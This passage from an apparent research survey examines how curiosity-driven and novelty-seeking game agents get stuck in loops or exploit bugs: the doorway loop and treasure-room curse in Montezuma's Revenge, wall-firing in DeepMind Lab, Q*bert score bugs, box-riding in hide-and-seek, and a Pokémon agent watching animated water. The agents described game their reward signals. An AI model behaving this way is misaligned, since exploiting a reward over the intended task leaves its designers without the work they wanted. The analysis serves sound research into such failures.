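A rough calculation shows why the agent may gain less by exploring further than by staying in its loop. Assume it can make one uncertain crossing every five steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 for curiosity reward, an endless series of such crossings is worth about 20 immediate ones, or $3.8\,D^2$. Now suppose there is an unseen room 100 steps away, with no curiosity reward on the way there, and the agent can resume its loop when it arrives. The agent would lose about $2.4\,D^2$ in reward from missed crossings, and discounting would reduce the reward for reaching the room to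 37 per cent of its value. The new room would therefore have to give a reward of about $6.6\,D^2$ to justify the trip, 35 times the average for one crossing. The five steps and the empty route are invented, but any regular nearby reward has the same advantage over a single distant one.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 0.1875 is calculated with one random draw per decision. But Burda and colleagues had each chosen action last for four frames, and in the scheme of Machado and colleagues the emulator draws again at every frame until the new action takes effect. The new action therefore applies for all four frames with probability 0.75, for at least three with probability 0.94, and for at least one with probability 0.996.

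The reward therefore depends on exactly where the agent stands. If it must move for all four frames to get through the doorway, the factor is 0.1875 as before. If three frames are enough, crossing is more certain and the factor drops to 0.059. If one frame is enough, the factor is about 0.004. Training would favour stopping at a distance where the outcome is least certain.

The forward model also has less information than the calculation assumes, because it receives a single frame and the chosen action but not the previous action. It may therefore be unable to tell a reversal, which the emulator can delay, from a continued run, which is unaffected. Some of the prediction error at the doorway may come from this missing information. Even a model that knew the previous action could not predict whether the emulator would delay a given reversal, so the loop would continue to produce curiosity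 reward.

#### How strong the evidence is

Burda and colleagues found the loop by examining the trained agent's behavior and explained it by reasoning about the formula. They did not report the curiosity reward at the doorway or a run of the same agent with sticky actions switched off. The explanation is still convincing because the source of randomness is known exactly and the agent stayed where that randomness has the largest visible effect.

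Later work by Jarrett and colleagues comes close to the missing comparison. They modified a forward-prediction agent so that it no longer earned reward for the unpredictable part of each outcome. In Montezuma's Revenge, the modified agent explored better than the original when sticky actions were used and performed as well as the original when they weren't. We would expect this result if sticky actions were holding the original agent back.

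Sticky actions don't disrupt every curious agent. *See, Hear, Explore* used a curiosity reward based on associations between images and sounds and found similar trends with and without sticky actions at a repeat probability of 0.25.

The size of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge is less certain than its direction. The October paper is inconsistent about whether the compared agents had recurrent policies, and each experiment used only a few random seeds. The paper also describes forward prediction as significantly worse in Solaris, although the final scores it lists are almost equal, at 3,246 and 3,282.

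In the original game, the same step from the same position always has the same result. The randomness in this case came from a setting that researchers had added to make their evaluations fairer. The agent therefore exploited an unintended dynamic, not a glitch in the game or the emulator.

Similar randomness occurs outside simulators. Machado and colleagues point out that in most problems of interest, an exact sequence of states and actions is difficult or impossible to reproduce. A robot whose wheels slip a little near the edge of a step faces the same kind of uncertainty as the agent at the doorway, because a small error in movement leads to a very different view.

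### The gun in DeepMind Lab

Savinov and colleagues came across another loop while testing their own curiosity reward, which the agent receives for reaching places far from anything in its memory of the current episode. They compared this reward with the forward-prediction method of Pathak and colleagues in DeepMind Lab, a research environment with first-person 3D mazes.

An agent had two minutes of game time to reach a goal as often as it could. Each success earned 10 points and returned the agent to a random place in the maze. The layout and wall textures changed with every episode, and Savinov and colleagues tested the agents on hundreds of mazes not used in training. The agents could move, turn and fire a laser-like gadget that was no use in these tasks. The gadget was part of the standard set of actions from earlier work, and the team had not added it to cause trouble.

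In the harder mazes, the forward-prediction agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as tagging the walls, which produced pictures that the forward model predicted badly. They think the result of a shot is predictable in principle, but predicting it requires a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. If so, firing earns reward because the model is inadequate rather than because the gun is a source of irreducible noise, and with a better model the reward would eventually fade.

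As with the television, inverse-dynamics features would not have filtered out the effect, because a burst of light on the wall shows that the agent has just fired.

The table gives average points over 30 runs for the three goal-reaching tasks. For the two tasks without a goal reward, it gives a coverage score based on how many grid squares the agent visited during an episode.

| Task | No curiosity reward | Forward prediction | Episodic curiosity |
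|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, sparse | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| Goal, very sparse | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Goal, sparse with doors | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Coverage, no task reward | 191 | 72 | 475 |
| Coverage, no task reward and no gun | 217 | 87 | 492 |

In the two harder goal tasks, the forward-prediction agent still scored slightly higher than the agent without a curiosity reward. The difference in the very sparse maze is well within the variation between runs. It is clearer in the task with doors, at 2.7 against 1.5. Firing wasted time, but it didn't cancel everything the agent gained from curiosity.

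The damage is much clearer without a task reward. An agent that also lacks a curiosity reward has nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random, yet it covered over two and a half times as much of the maze as the forward-prediction agent. The forward-prediction agent's coverage rose early in training and then declined, even as its curiosity reward kept rising. Firing was also more prominent than in the goal tasks.

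#### Taking the gun away

Savinov and colleagues then removed the firing action and trained the agents again. The forward-prediction agent's coverage rose only from 72 to 87, while that of the agent without any reward rose from 191 to 217. Forward prediction thus went from 38 to just 40 per cent of the no-reward agent's coverage, which suggests that the gun was not its main problem.

Videos showed the agent getting stuck close to walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that small movements change the view most when a wall is near, which makes the next image harder to predict. The coverage figures don't depend on this hypothesis. The gun had been one source of prediction error, and without it the agent found another and explored only slightly more of the maze.

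The comparison comes from a team with a competing method, so its implementation of the older one deserves scrutiny. The team tested its version of the older method on a fixed maze in ViZDoom, where the agent could only move forwards and turn. It matched the published results and eventually reached the goal every time, even from the most distant starting point, so a simple programming error is an unlikely explanation for the firing. The test also shows that the same curiosity reward can work well in an unchanging maze where the agent has no gun and can learn what each wall looks like.

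### A television the agent carries with it

In a larger version of the television experiment in the same paper, Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images. In three versions, an extra action switched to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs. A fourth showed new visual noise at every step whatever the agent did, and a fifth changed the noise only when the agent used the extra action.

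In the sparse maze, the forward-prediction agent's score fell from 23.8 to between 6.9 and 10.5. The agent with no curiosity reward, which had no reason to watch the pictures, fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6 and lost more points than the forward-prediction agent in four of the five versions. The forward-prediction agent's drop is therefore not strong evidence for the noisy-TV problem. The overlay hid part of the maze and gave the network irrelevant images to process, which would make the task harder for any agent.

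The difference between the two agents is clearer in the very sparse maze. The agent without curiosity scored 8.6 before the change and between 6.1 and 8.7 after it. The agent with forward prediction dropped from 11.2 to between 3.8 and 6.0, and scored lower than the agent without curiosity in all five versions. The random images evidently did some harm through the curiosity reward.

That harm may not have come from the agent pressing the button. Noise that changes at every step adds the same reward on average whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Yet forward prediction scored 6.0 with this constant noise and 5.7 when the agent controlled the noise, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Constant noise can still do damage by adding large fluctuations to the reward, which make it harder for the agent to notice when it has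 found something new. This explains the scores at least as well as the idea that the agent kept pressing the button to change the picture.

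## Emulator limits, game bugs and physics flaws reached by novelty-seeking search

The television, the doorway and the gun behaved as their programmers intended. In other cases, the software itself went wrong while a novelty-seeking program was running it. Curiosity usually has a smaller part in the original reports of these faults than in later retellings, where people often credit it with finding them.

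### Pong with a curious agent on both sides

In most Atari games the player faces a program with fixed tactics. Burda and colleagues wondered how much of their agents' skill came from having such an opponent, so they used curiosity-driven agents to control both paddles in two-player Pong. The two sides shared the early layers of one network, which processed the screen image. Separate output layers chose each paddle's move, so every decision was a pair of moves, with 36 possible pairs if each paddle has six possible moves.

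Every point for one side counted against the other, so the score could not measure progress, and the team plotted the length of the games instead. Rallies became longer and more frequent during training, although neither side received a reward for returning the ball. The curve then jumps suddenly at the point where the emulator started to cycle its colours and stopped responding.

Burda and colleagues describe the breakdown in one passage as the emulator no longer responding to the agent's actions, and in another as the policy failing because of the radical change of colours. Both may have happened. The network had learned to play from screens with one fixed background, and a new background changes the grey level of almost every pixel it receives.

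#### Why long rallies paid

In Pong, the ball's angle depends on where it strikes the paddle, so a small error in the forward model's estimate of the contact point grows as the ball crosses the court. When one side misses, the game serves again, and the model has already trained on many serves. Its predictions are therefore more likely to be wrong during a rally than during a string of lost points.

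The team explains its Breakout results in much this way. Longer play leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. The team doesn't explain its Pong results this way, so the explanation there rests on the analogy and on the steady growth of the rallies. In ordinary Pong, a curious agent playing against the built-in opponent also prolonged play instead of trying to win, which supports the same explanation.

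#### Whether the agent sought the colours

People often cite this case as an agent exploiting an emulator bug to earn curiosity reward. That reading is plausible because a forward model cannot predict which random colour comes next, so the cycling background should have produced prediction error at every step, much as the random television channels did. This error would have rewarded an agent for returning to the colours after it first reached them.

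But the colours cannot explain why the rallies were already getting longer before any game reached the limit. Discounting also limits their influence. At 0.99, the discount factor the team later used for curiosity reward, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004 per cent of its full value, so the colours could have affected the agent's choices only in the last few hundred steps before the limit. In those steps, the agent would reach the colours by keeping the ball in play, which it had been learning to do anyway.

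Two simple experiments would distinguish between the explanations. The team could have restarted the emulator shortly before the limit and checked whether rallies still grew to that length, or it could have recorded the curiosity reward before and after the colours changed. Without either, the results show that long rallies earned reward, but not that the agent was trying to reach the fault.

#### What made the colours change

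The cycling might have been deliberate, because Atari built a feature into its home computers that looks very similar. The magazine COMPUTE! (1984) explained that if nobody touched the keyboard for 8.5 minutes, all the colours began to cycle at reduced brightness. This stopped a still picture from burning into the television screen. Atari called it attract mode, after the way arcade machines play by themselves to draw in customers.

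The magazine was describing computers with keyboards, however, and the Pong agent was playing on an emulated Atari 2600 console. The agent was also sending moves throughout, so a timer that waits for an idle player should not have run out. A game cartridge could have had its own timer that worked differently. At 60 frames a second, 8.5 minutes is 30,600 frames, or 7,650 decisions for an agent that acts every fourth frame. A very long game of Pong could last that long, but the similar timing would be only suggestive evidence.

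The cause remains unsettled. If the colours came from a screen-protection feature, the agent encountered unintended dynamics, and Burda and colleagues were wrong to say that the rallies broke the emulator. Even then, the loss of control would still need an explanation.

#### Freezes without curiosity

Agents that play for the score run into emulator faults too. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) removed the usual limit on game length to compare agents fairly with human record-holders. Without the limit, some games of BattleZone and, less often, Yars' Revenge never ended, because the emulator reached a state in which more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor finished the game. A single occurrence was enough to hamper an agent's whole training.

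Toromanoff and colleagues found these bugs by chance and expected other games to contain more. They dealt with the problem by stopping any game in which the agent had gone five minutes without a reward. Their experience further weakens the argument from Pong, because very long play can be enough to reach a fault, whatever reward kept the agent playing.

### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

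A different kind of search has a better claim to have exploited a bug. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that curious agents lose track of promising places. Once an agent has used up the curiosity reward along a route, nothing leads it back to the unexplored area at the far end. Their program keeps an explicit archive of where it has been, and repeats five steps:

1. It shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 greyscale picture with very few shades. All screens that shrink to the same picture belong to one "cell".
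2. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that it has seldom visited or chosen.
3. It restores the emulator to the state saved with that cell, so it does not have to play its way back.
4. It presses random buttons for 100 steps, with a 95 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous press.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route with the better one.

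This first phase uses no neural network and no curiosity reward. Novelty affects which cells the program starts from and what it stores, and the program uses the game score to choose between two routes to the same cell.

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room. Normally the game moves the player to the next level after some time. A particular sequence of actions prevents this, and the player can stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Atari enthusiasts already called this bug the "treasure room curse".

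Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, for 1.2 billion game frames each. The program finished the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. This is the clearest count here of how often a search exploited a fault.

#### How the score kept the search there

The program presses buttons at random, so it first triggered the curse by chance. Favoring rarely visited cells helped it reach the treasure room. After that, the score mattered, because each extra gem produced a better route that replaced the old one.

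The score also affected where the program searched next. For the version that used only shrunken screens, the settings give each cell a weight of approximately

$$W = 1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{c+0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{v+0.001}} ,$$

where $c$ is the number of times the program has chosen the cell as a starting point and $v$ is the number of times it has visited it. The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to its weight. When the program finds a better route to a cell, it sets $c$ back to zero but leaves $v$ alone. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted this because a new way of reaching a place may open up new possibilities.

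A treasure-room cell that the program has chosen 100 times and visited 1,000 times has a weight of about 1.02. If the program then reaches the same cell with another 1,000 points, $c$ returns to zero and the weight rises to about 4.17, which makes the cell four times as likely to be chosen. After one further choice the weight drops to 1.11, but the next gem can raise it again. A rising score could therefore make a familiar room count as under-explored. This effect follows from the published formula, but Ecoffet and colleagues did not measure how much it contributed.

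Another version defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, and multiplied a cell's weight by 0.1 for each level it was behind the furthest one reached. The bug was still available, and the rule for replacing routes was the same. Over 50 runs, this version completed nine levels on average, and none of its highest-scoring routes triggered the curse, because advancing to new levels had become the better way to collect points.

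A curiosity reward would have faded as the treasure room became familiar, but the game gives the same 1,000 points for every gem.

In a second phase, the team trained a neural network to do at least as well as the stored routes, with random disturbances added to the game. Routes that used the curse would have required the network to match scores that came from waiting in one room, so the team discarded every route that had not reached the highest level in its archive. This bug traps the player in the treasure room, which means a route that reached a new level cannot have triggered it on the previous level.

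#### Death as a shortcut

In the same paper, Ecoffet and colleagues describe a trick in Pitfall!, a game in which the player runs through 255 jungle rooms. A character who enters a room from the right and then loses a life reappears on the left, past any hazards in the middle. The game is working as programmed, so this is an unintended dynamic rather than a bug. Partly for this reason, they let the search continue after a death in Pitfall!, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge they ended the episode. They don't say how often the best routes relied on the trick.

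### Scores that stop at a million

The follow-up study, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), reports two faults in the Arcade Learning Environment itself. One prevented scores from going above a million, which mattered in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record was 1.2 million and the trained agents averaged 1.73 million. The team fixed this fault to compare them. To work around the second fault, the team ended episodes at the first death in one version of its method.

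The study also lists the best scores that the search phase found in 55 Atari games, and an odd pattern runs through them. In seven games the average lies between 998,800 and 999,999:

| Game | Search phase | Average human |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 999,999 | 17,668 |
| Yars' Revenge | 999,998 | 54,577 |
| Frostbite | 999,990 | 4,335 |
| Q*bert | 999,975 | 13,455 |
| Road Runner | 999,900 | 7,845 |
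| Asterix | 999,500 | 8,503 |
| BattleZone | 998,800 | 37,188 |

Seven unrelated games are unlikely to run out of points at the same score by chance, so the most likely reason is a limit on six-digit scores. Toromanoff and colleagues mention score counters that roll over, causing a sudden negative score, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring route would stop just before such a drop. Ecoffet and colleagues don't discuss the pattern, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the search reached them through good play or a bug in the individual game.

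If the explanation is right, the search hit a software limit that kept the score from rising further, so reaching that limit offered no advantage.

### A new bug in the middle room

A more recent search program found a previously undocumented fault in Montezuma's Revenge, a game researchers had studied for about a decade. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use copies of the game, called particles, to explore in parallel. In their experiments, each particle takes random actions for 3 to 20 steps. The program then selects a winner and moves any particle that has died to the winner's position. Every so often, it moves all the others there too.

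They measure novelty as the error from random network distillation, but use it only to break ties between particles with equal game scores. Otherwise, the living particle with the highest score wins.

The bug is in the room with the torch and the rolling skull. If the character jumps left from the rope on the right and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points as though the character had used it properly. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the character can fetch it and repeat the sequence for as long as the game lasts.

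Suppose one particle has 5,000 points and is in a new room, while another has 5,100 points after another trip through the loop. The second wins, even if its surroundings are familiar. Each further trip widens its lead, and the program keeps moving the other particles into the loop. Mhammedi and Cohan say that this trapped the search on one level and prevented further exploration.

Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge that particles usually tie on score, so the novelty measure determines most selections. When the team instead chose winners at random among the surviving particles, the search did not complete the first level. Novelty therefore drove most of the exploration, and the score then kept the search at the bug.

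To remove the loop, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector for this one bug. Whenever a particle earns points, the detector compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored pictures of the room. If they match, it checks the last four frames for the burst of movement that a jump from the rope produces. A particle that meets both conditions counts as dead and cannot become the winner. For the treasure room curse, they used a cruder rule that threw out any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

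#### Back and forth between two rooms, for a different reason

Some of the best policies that Mhammedi and Cohan later trained from these searches move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears. Collecting the key there is quicker than travelling to distant rooms for other keys, and it can help them finish a level sooner. On video this would look much like the forward-prediction agent's loop at the doorway, but that loop has a quite different cause.

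The reappearing key is part of the game, and some levels require the player to use the first room's key several times. The behaviour therefore involves no bug and no curiosity reward, but a viewer who saw only the movement could not tell whether it involved either.

### Physics simulators

A curious agent seems likely to find faults in physics engines. Fast or awkward movements can leave two solid objects overlapping at the end of a time step. The engine then pushes them apart, sometimes violently, and where they end up can depend on tiny differences in how far they overlapped.

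This could produce lasting prediction error. In the robot simulation in Ecoffet and colleagues' second study, each action covers 80 simulator steps. If a small difference in position doubled every ten steps during a violent collision, it would be 256 times as large by the end of one action. Even without randomness, a model that did not receive precise enough starting positions would keep making errors, and an agent rewarded for prediction error could keep causing collisions. None of the experiments described here tested this.

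#### A robot that throws

The robot in that study had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The archive search sorted states by the position of the gripper, whether the robot was touching or holding the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and, where there were doors, the positions of the door and latch. The robot was rewarded only when the object reached the target shelf.

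The search found widely different solutions, including some where the robot placed the object gently on the shelf and others where it threw it there. Throwing doesn't depend on a simulator error, since a real robot can throw things too, though it may not be what one expects from "put the object on the shelf". To guard against careless placement, the second phase deducted a point if the object left the shelf and made the agent continue for up to 54 steps after a success.

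The team also trained an agent in this simulator with an actual curiosity reward, a count-based bonus for the first time it entered a cell in each episode. Touching the object led to new cells and so earned the bonus, but the agent never learned to grasp reliably and found no task reward in two billion frames of training. The paper describes this as a failure to explore and does not mention the agent exploiting the physics.

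In the two Roboschool scenes from Burda and colleagues' study, the curious agents learned something like walking and how to strike balls that came near them. The paper does not link either behaviour to a simulator error.

#### Exploits that the designers ruled out beforehand

Mhammedi and Cohan also tried their program in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, with a robot hand and with a four-legged "ant" in a maze. They closed off several loopholes in advance. The program counts an ant as dead if it has flipped over, even if it reaches the goal at that moment. For the hand, they listed which parts must touch which object, so a hand resting on the table cannot earn the reward for touching the hammer. A hand that loses hold of the object also counts as dead.

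Precautions like this make published results a poor guide to how often exploits occur. A particle that found a useful way to tumble through the maze would have disappeared at the next redistribution, without appearing in the results.

### Stories about evolution and competition

Many of the best-known simulator exploits come from digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the more successful ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about digital evolution from more than 50 researchers and sorts them into four groups: badly specified goals, unintended debugging, solutions better than the experimenters thought possible, and solutions that resemble those of living things. In the unintended debugging cases, the evolving programs exploited software or hardware errors that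 nobody had known about.

Lehman and colleagues use "surprising" in their title to mean that an outcome differed greatly from what the experimenter expected. A curiosity reward instead measures the error of the agent's own model, which a digital organism usually lacks. Most engineering uses of digital evolution select candidates with a fitness function, a formula that scores each one against the researcher's goal and so serves as a task reward. Open-ended digital evolution has no fitness function, but its organisms compete for resources such as processor time and gain none for novelty itself.

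Novelty search, a branch of evolutionary computing, comes close to curiosity because it favours candidates whose behaviour is far from anything seen before. It doesn't reward prediction error, but an exploit found this way would still be relevant here.

The collection also cannot show how common exploits are. Its editors asked researchers for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions, which favored striking stories.

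#### Q*bert

One story in the collection comes from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which used an evolution strategy to train networks to play Atari games. The strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a network, lets each play, and combines the weights of the highest scorers. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour while avoiding enemies.

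The method found two odd ways to play. In the first, the character waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The character loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for a new one, and the network keeps repeating the manoeuvre. This degenerate loop uses the game's ordinary rules.

The second is a real bug. After completing the first level, the character hops about apparently at random, the cubes start blinking, and the score shoots up while the game fails to move on to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues selected networks by game score alone, and their method kept this behavior because the bug gave an enormous score, although retellings sometimes present it as the work of a curious agent.

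#### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents raise the same problem, because they were also trained on a task reward. Two teams competed in a simulated room with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. Among other tricks, seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, which the designers had not expected the physics to allow. Competition drove both teams to find new tactics, and the tactics lasted because they helped a team win.

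### How many cases pass the test

The table applies the three-part test for a curiosity-driven exploit to each case.

| Case | What kept the behaviour going | Curiosity reward? | Unintended? | Evidence that it paid curiosity reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing colours in Pong | Prediction error from long rallies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freezes in BattleZone | Nothing; the game was stuck | No | Yes | No |
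| Treasure room curse | Game score | No | Yes | No |
| Key loop in the middle room | Game score, with novelty as a tie-breaker | No | Yes | No |
| Thrown object | Reward for reaching the shelf | No | Arguably | No |
| Q*bert bug | Game score | No | Yes | No |
| Riding boxes in hide-and-seek | Team reward | No | Yes | No |

None of the seven cases passes, although Pong comes closest. Two other cases do pass, the doorway loop in Montezuma's Revenge and the firing in DeepMind Lab. In both, the software was working as programmed.

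## Danger, flashing screens and scenery: novelty by the measure but not to a player

A curious agent can also get stuck where there is no bug and little or no randomness. Its designer usually wants it to reach unexplored parts of a game, but its software measures something simpler, such as how unfamiliar a screen looks. Agents have settled on jumping over the same skull repeatedly, which soon stops being new to a human player, and on watching the water move in Pokémon, which few people play the game to see.

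### Jumping over skulls

The random network distillation agent that kept jumping over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge also moved in between laser gates, and Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. This behaviour often began once the agent could no longer reliably gain points, which the team judged from the agent's estimate of its future score.

The team suspects that dangerous moments are rare in the agent's experience, which is plausible. A character is above a skull for only a few frames, and a badly timed jump ends in death, but it can stand on a safe ledge indefinitely. The predictor therefore trains on far more pictures of the ledge and makes larger errors on pictures of the jump.

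A plot in the paper gives some support for this. It shows the curiosity reward during the first episode in which the agent picked up the torch. On the way, the agent crossed 17 rooms and collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet. Burda and colleagues matched many of the spikes in the reward to events. Most of the spikes they labelled involved danger, with eight narrow escapes from an enemy and four lost lives. Another three came from passing a difficult obstacle and two from picking up an object.

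So narrow escapes did earn extra curiosity reward, even when they were no longer entirely new. But the curve comes from an episode in which the agent was still making progress, and it doesn't show what the agent earned by jumping over one skull repeatedly. Each jump also gives the predictor another example to learn from, so if the reward came only from rarity, it should eventually disappear as the agent kept jumping.

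The behavior may persist because the skull moves and the bridges come and go. The character's position and the hazard's position or state combine to make many slightly different screens, all of which the predictor has to learn. If so, danger matters less than motion. Giving the agent a harmless moving object to jump over would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

The way the agent counted its rewards may explain why the behaviour started when it did. Only its return from points was episodic, so when it died it lost any points it still expected but little of its future curiosity reward. Once it expected no more points, even a small curiosity reward could make a risky jump worthwhile. Burda and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from how they set up the two returns.

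The same agent got too little reward for a discovery that would interest a player much more. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and is then used up. To get through the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier ones shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent rarely stumbled on the strategy. Saving a key changes the picture on the screen much less than jumping over a skull, which changes it at once.

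They conclude that their curiosity reward is good enough for local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch or avoid an object, but not for coordinating decisions over a long time. The jumping looks like local exploration that continues after the agent has nothing useful left to find nearby.

### Bowling for the scoreboard

OpenAI reported that an agent trained only on curiosity reward learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than agents trained directly on the game's clipped points. The researchers think this happened because the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict.

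The agent did not receive the score as a reward. OpenAI explains that a change in the score could earn the agent curiosity reward only if the score appeared on the screen and the change was hard to predict. A flashing display can meet both conditions even if its timing is fixed, because a model given only a few recent frames may be unable to predict when the next flash will come.

In Bowling, the agent had to bowl another strike to see the unpredictable flashing again, whereas the agent in the maze could change the television channel without getting any closer to the goal. If the Bowling display had flashed after every gutter ball instead, the same curiosity reward could have trained the agent to bowl very badly.

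The curious agent's win over agents trained on points is less impressive than it sounds, because those agents learned from clipped rewards. Atari researchers commonly clip rewards, typically by limiting each one to between −1 and +1, so that the same training settings work for games with very different scores. If a game gives nine points for one roll and one point for another, both then count as +1, and the agent has little reason to prefer the better roll. The curious agent might not have beaten an agent that received the full points.

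It is also uncertain whether the scoreboard was the cause. Knocking down all the pins is itself a large change to the screen, and the agent may have earned curiosity reward for that. Covering the scoreboard and retraining the agent would settle this. Until someone does, Bowling is a likely case of an agent playing well for the wrong reason.

### Admiring the scenery in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game for the handheld Game Boy. The player walks through towns, caves and forests, catching creatures and training them for battles. In October 2023 Peter Whidden published a video about training an agent to play it, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, he ran 40 sessions at a time, each lasting two hours of game time, and rewarded the agent whenever noticeably different pixels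 appeared on the screen.

One agent playing Pokémon Red stopped in Pallet Town, where the game begins, and stood looking at the water. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* describes animated water and grass there, and characters pacing back and forth. It quotes Whidden as saying that, under the objective he had set, "admiring the scenery" was more rewarding than exploring the rest of the world. In the video, the chapter on distraction comes before the one on a reward for raising the creatures' levels, so novelty may have been the agent's only reward at that stage.

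Scenery can earn this kind of reward even when it isn't random. Suppose the water cycles through four pictures and two characters each pace among ten squares. Together they can produce 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 different screens while the player's character stands still. A forward model might learn to predict much of this movement, which would then produce little prediction error. A measure that compares screens would still count each combination as novel the first time the agent saw it.

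Walking also produces new screens, and far more of them in the long run. But an untrained agent moves more or less at random and spends much of its time in places it has already seen, while the animation keeps changing no matter what the agent does. That probably explains how standing still could earn more novelty reward than walking.

The case passes all three parts of the test for a curiosity-driven exploit. The agent was earning a novelty reward, Whidden had not intended it to stand and watch, and he says watching earned more of that reward than exploring did. The press reports give no reward curves to confirm this last part.

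#### Changing what counts as new

80 Level's *AI Learns to Play Pokemon Red* reports that the rules had to change because the agent got more reward from the view than from exploring, but it doesn't describe the new rules. One remedy would be to require a larger change before a screen counts as new. A Game Boy screen has 160 by 144 pixels, or 23,040, and a character in Pokémon Red fills a square of 16 by 16. When one character moves to the next square, at most 512 pixels change, about 2 per cent of the screen. When the player's character walks, the whole background scrolls. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the agent would therefore get no reward for watching one character pace but would still get it for most walking, although several things moving at once could exceed the threshold.

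Whidden, who publishes his code as PWhiddy, later replaced the comparison of screens with a reward based on map coordinates in the second version of *PokemonRedExperiments*, from October 2024. An agent that stands still stays at the same coordinates, so it gets no reward from moving water. The project's notes don't link this change to the scenery, and it can't have been what first fixed the problem, because the agent in the 2023 video had already gone on to beat the first gym.

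Whidden also co-wrote a later study that uses such a reward, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). The agent earned 0.005 for each new map coordinate it visited within an episode, and larger rewards for completing story events, healing its creatures and raising their levels. The aim was to complete roughly the first fifth of the game. The researchers also ran the agent with no reward for new coordinates and with one ten times as large.

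| | Coordinates visited | Events completed | Beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No navigation reward | 35 | 13.4 | 0% |
| Standard reward | 4,275 | 51.8 | 99% |
| Ten times the reward | 3,284 | 16.4 | 4% |
| Skilled human players | 1,997 | 50.5 | 100% |

Without the navigation reward, the agent hardly left the starting town. With ten times the reward, it did almost nothing except explore, avoiding battles and menus because they took steps it could use to reach new squares. It still visited fewer squares on average than the standard agent, whose runs varied a lot. Part of the reason may be that each completed event extended the episode by 2,048 steps, so an agent that ignored the story had less time to explore. The route to the rest of the map also includes beating the first gym leader.

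The human players reached every milestone while visiting fewer than half as many squares as the standard agent. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for healing, the agent visited even more squares, 5,637 on average, but completed only 43 events. Coordinates are a much better guide to progress than moving pixels, but an agent can still visit many of them without getting far in the game.

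They also require information that a player never sees as numbers. The researchers had to read the coordinates from the emulator's memory, and they gave the agent an extra picture showing which nearby squares it had already visited. The researchers suggest that curiosity or random network distillation might one day make that picture unnecessary. Either would bring back a reward calculated from the screen, and with it some chance of rewarding the agent for watching moving scenery.

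Some record of earlier visits does seem necessary. In *PokeRL* (2026), another project on the same game, an agent with no explicit record of its visits kept returning to areas it had already explored.

#### A healing loop that had nothing to do with novelty

The best-known loop in Pleines and colleagues' experiments came from the healing reward. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Both creatures had a move that drained health from the other, so a battle could go on almost forever and the agent could collect the healing reward many times. These agents healed 399 times per run on average, against about 13 for the standard agent, and none reached the next city. When the team removed the healing reward, 26 per cent of Bulbasaur agents reached it.

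On video, a Bulbasaur that won't leave a cave looks much like an agent that won't leave the waterside. But the agent in the cave was exploiting a task reward, because the researchers had chosen the healing reward as a sign of progress in the game.

### The same new place in every episode

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) used screen novelty for a different purpose, to test whether agents can improve from their own experience without rewards from the game or instructions from people. The team built 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games for the test. They trained small curious agents to find unusual moments of play, and a larger model that handles images and text turned those moments into written advice.

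The novelty reward works in four steps:

1. The software divides the screen into 360 patches of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. It turns each patch into two numbers with a fixed random formula, which gives a list of 720 numbers for the whole screen.
3. It compares this list with the lists stored from earlier screens, using cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
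4. It pays the agent one minus the highest similarity it finds.

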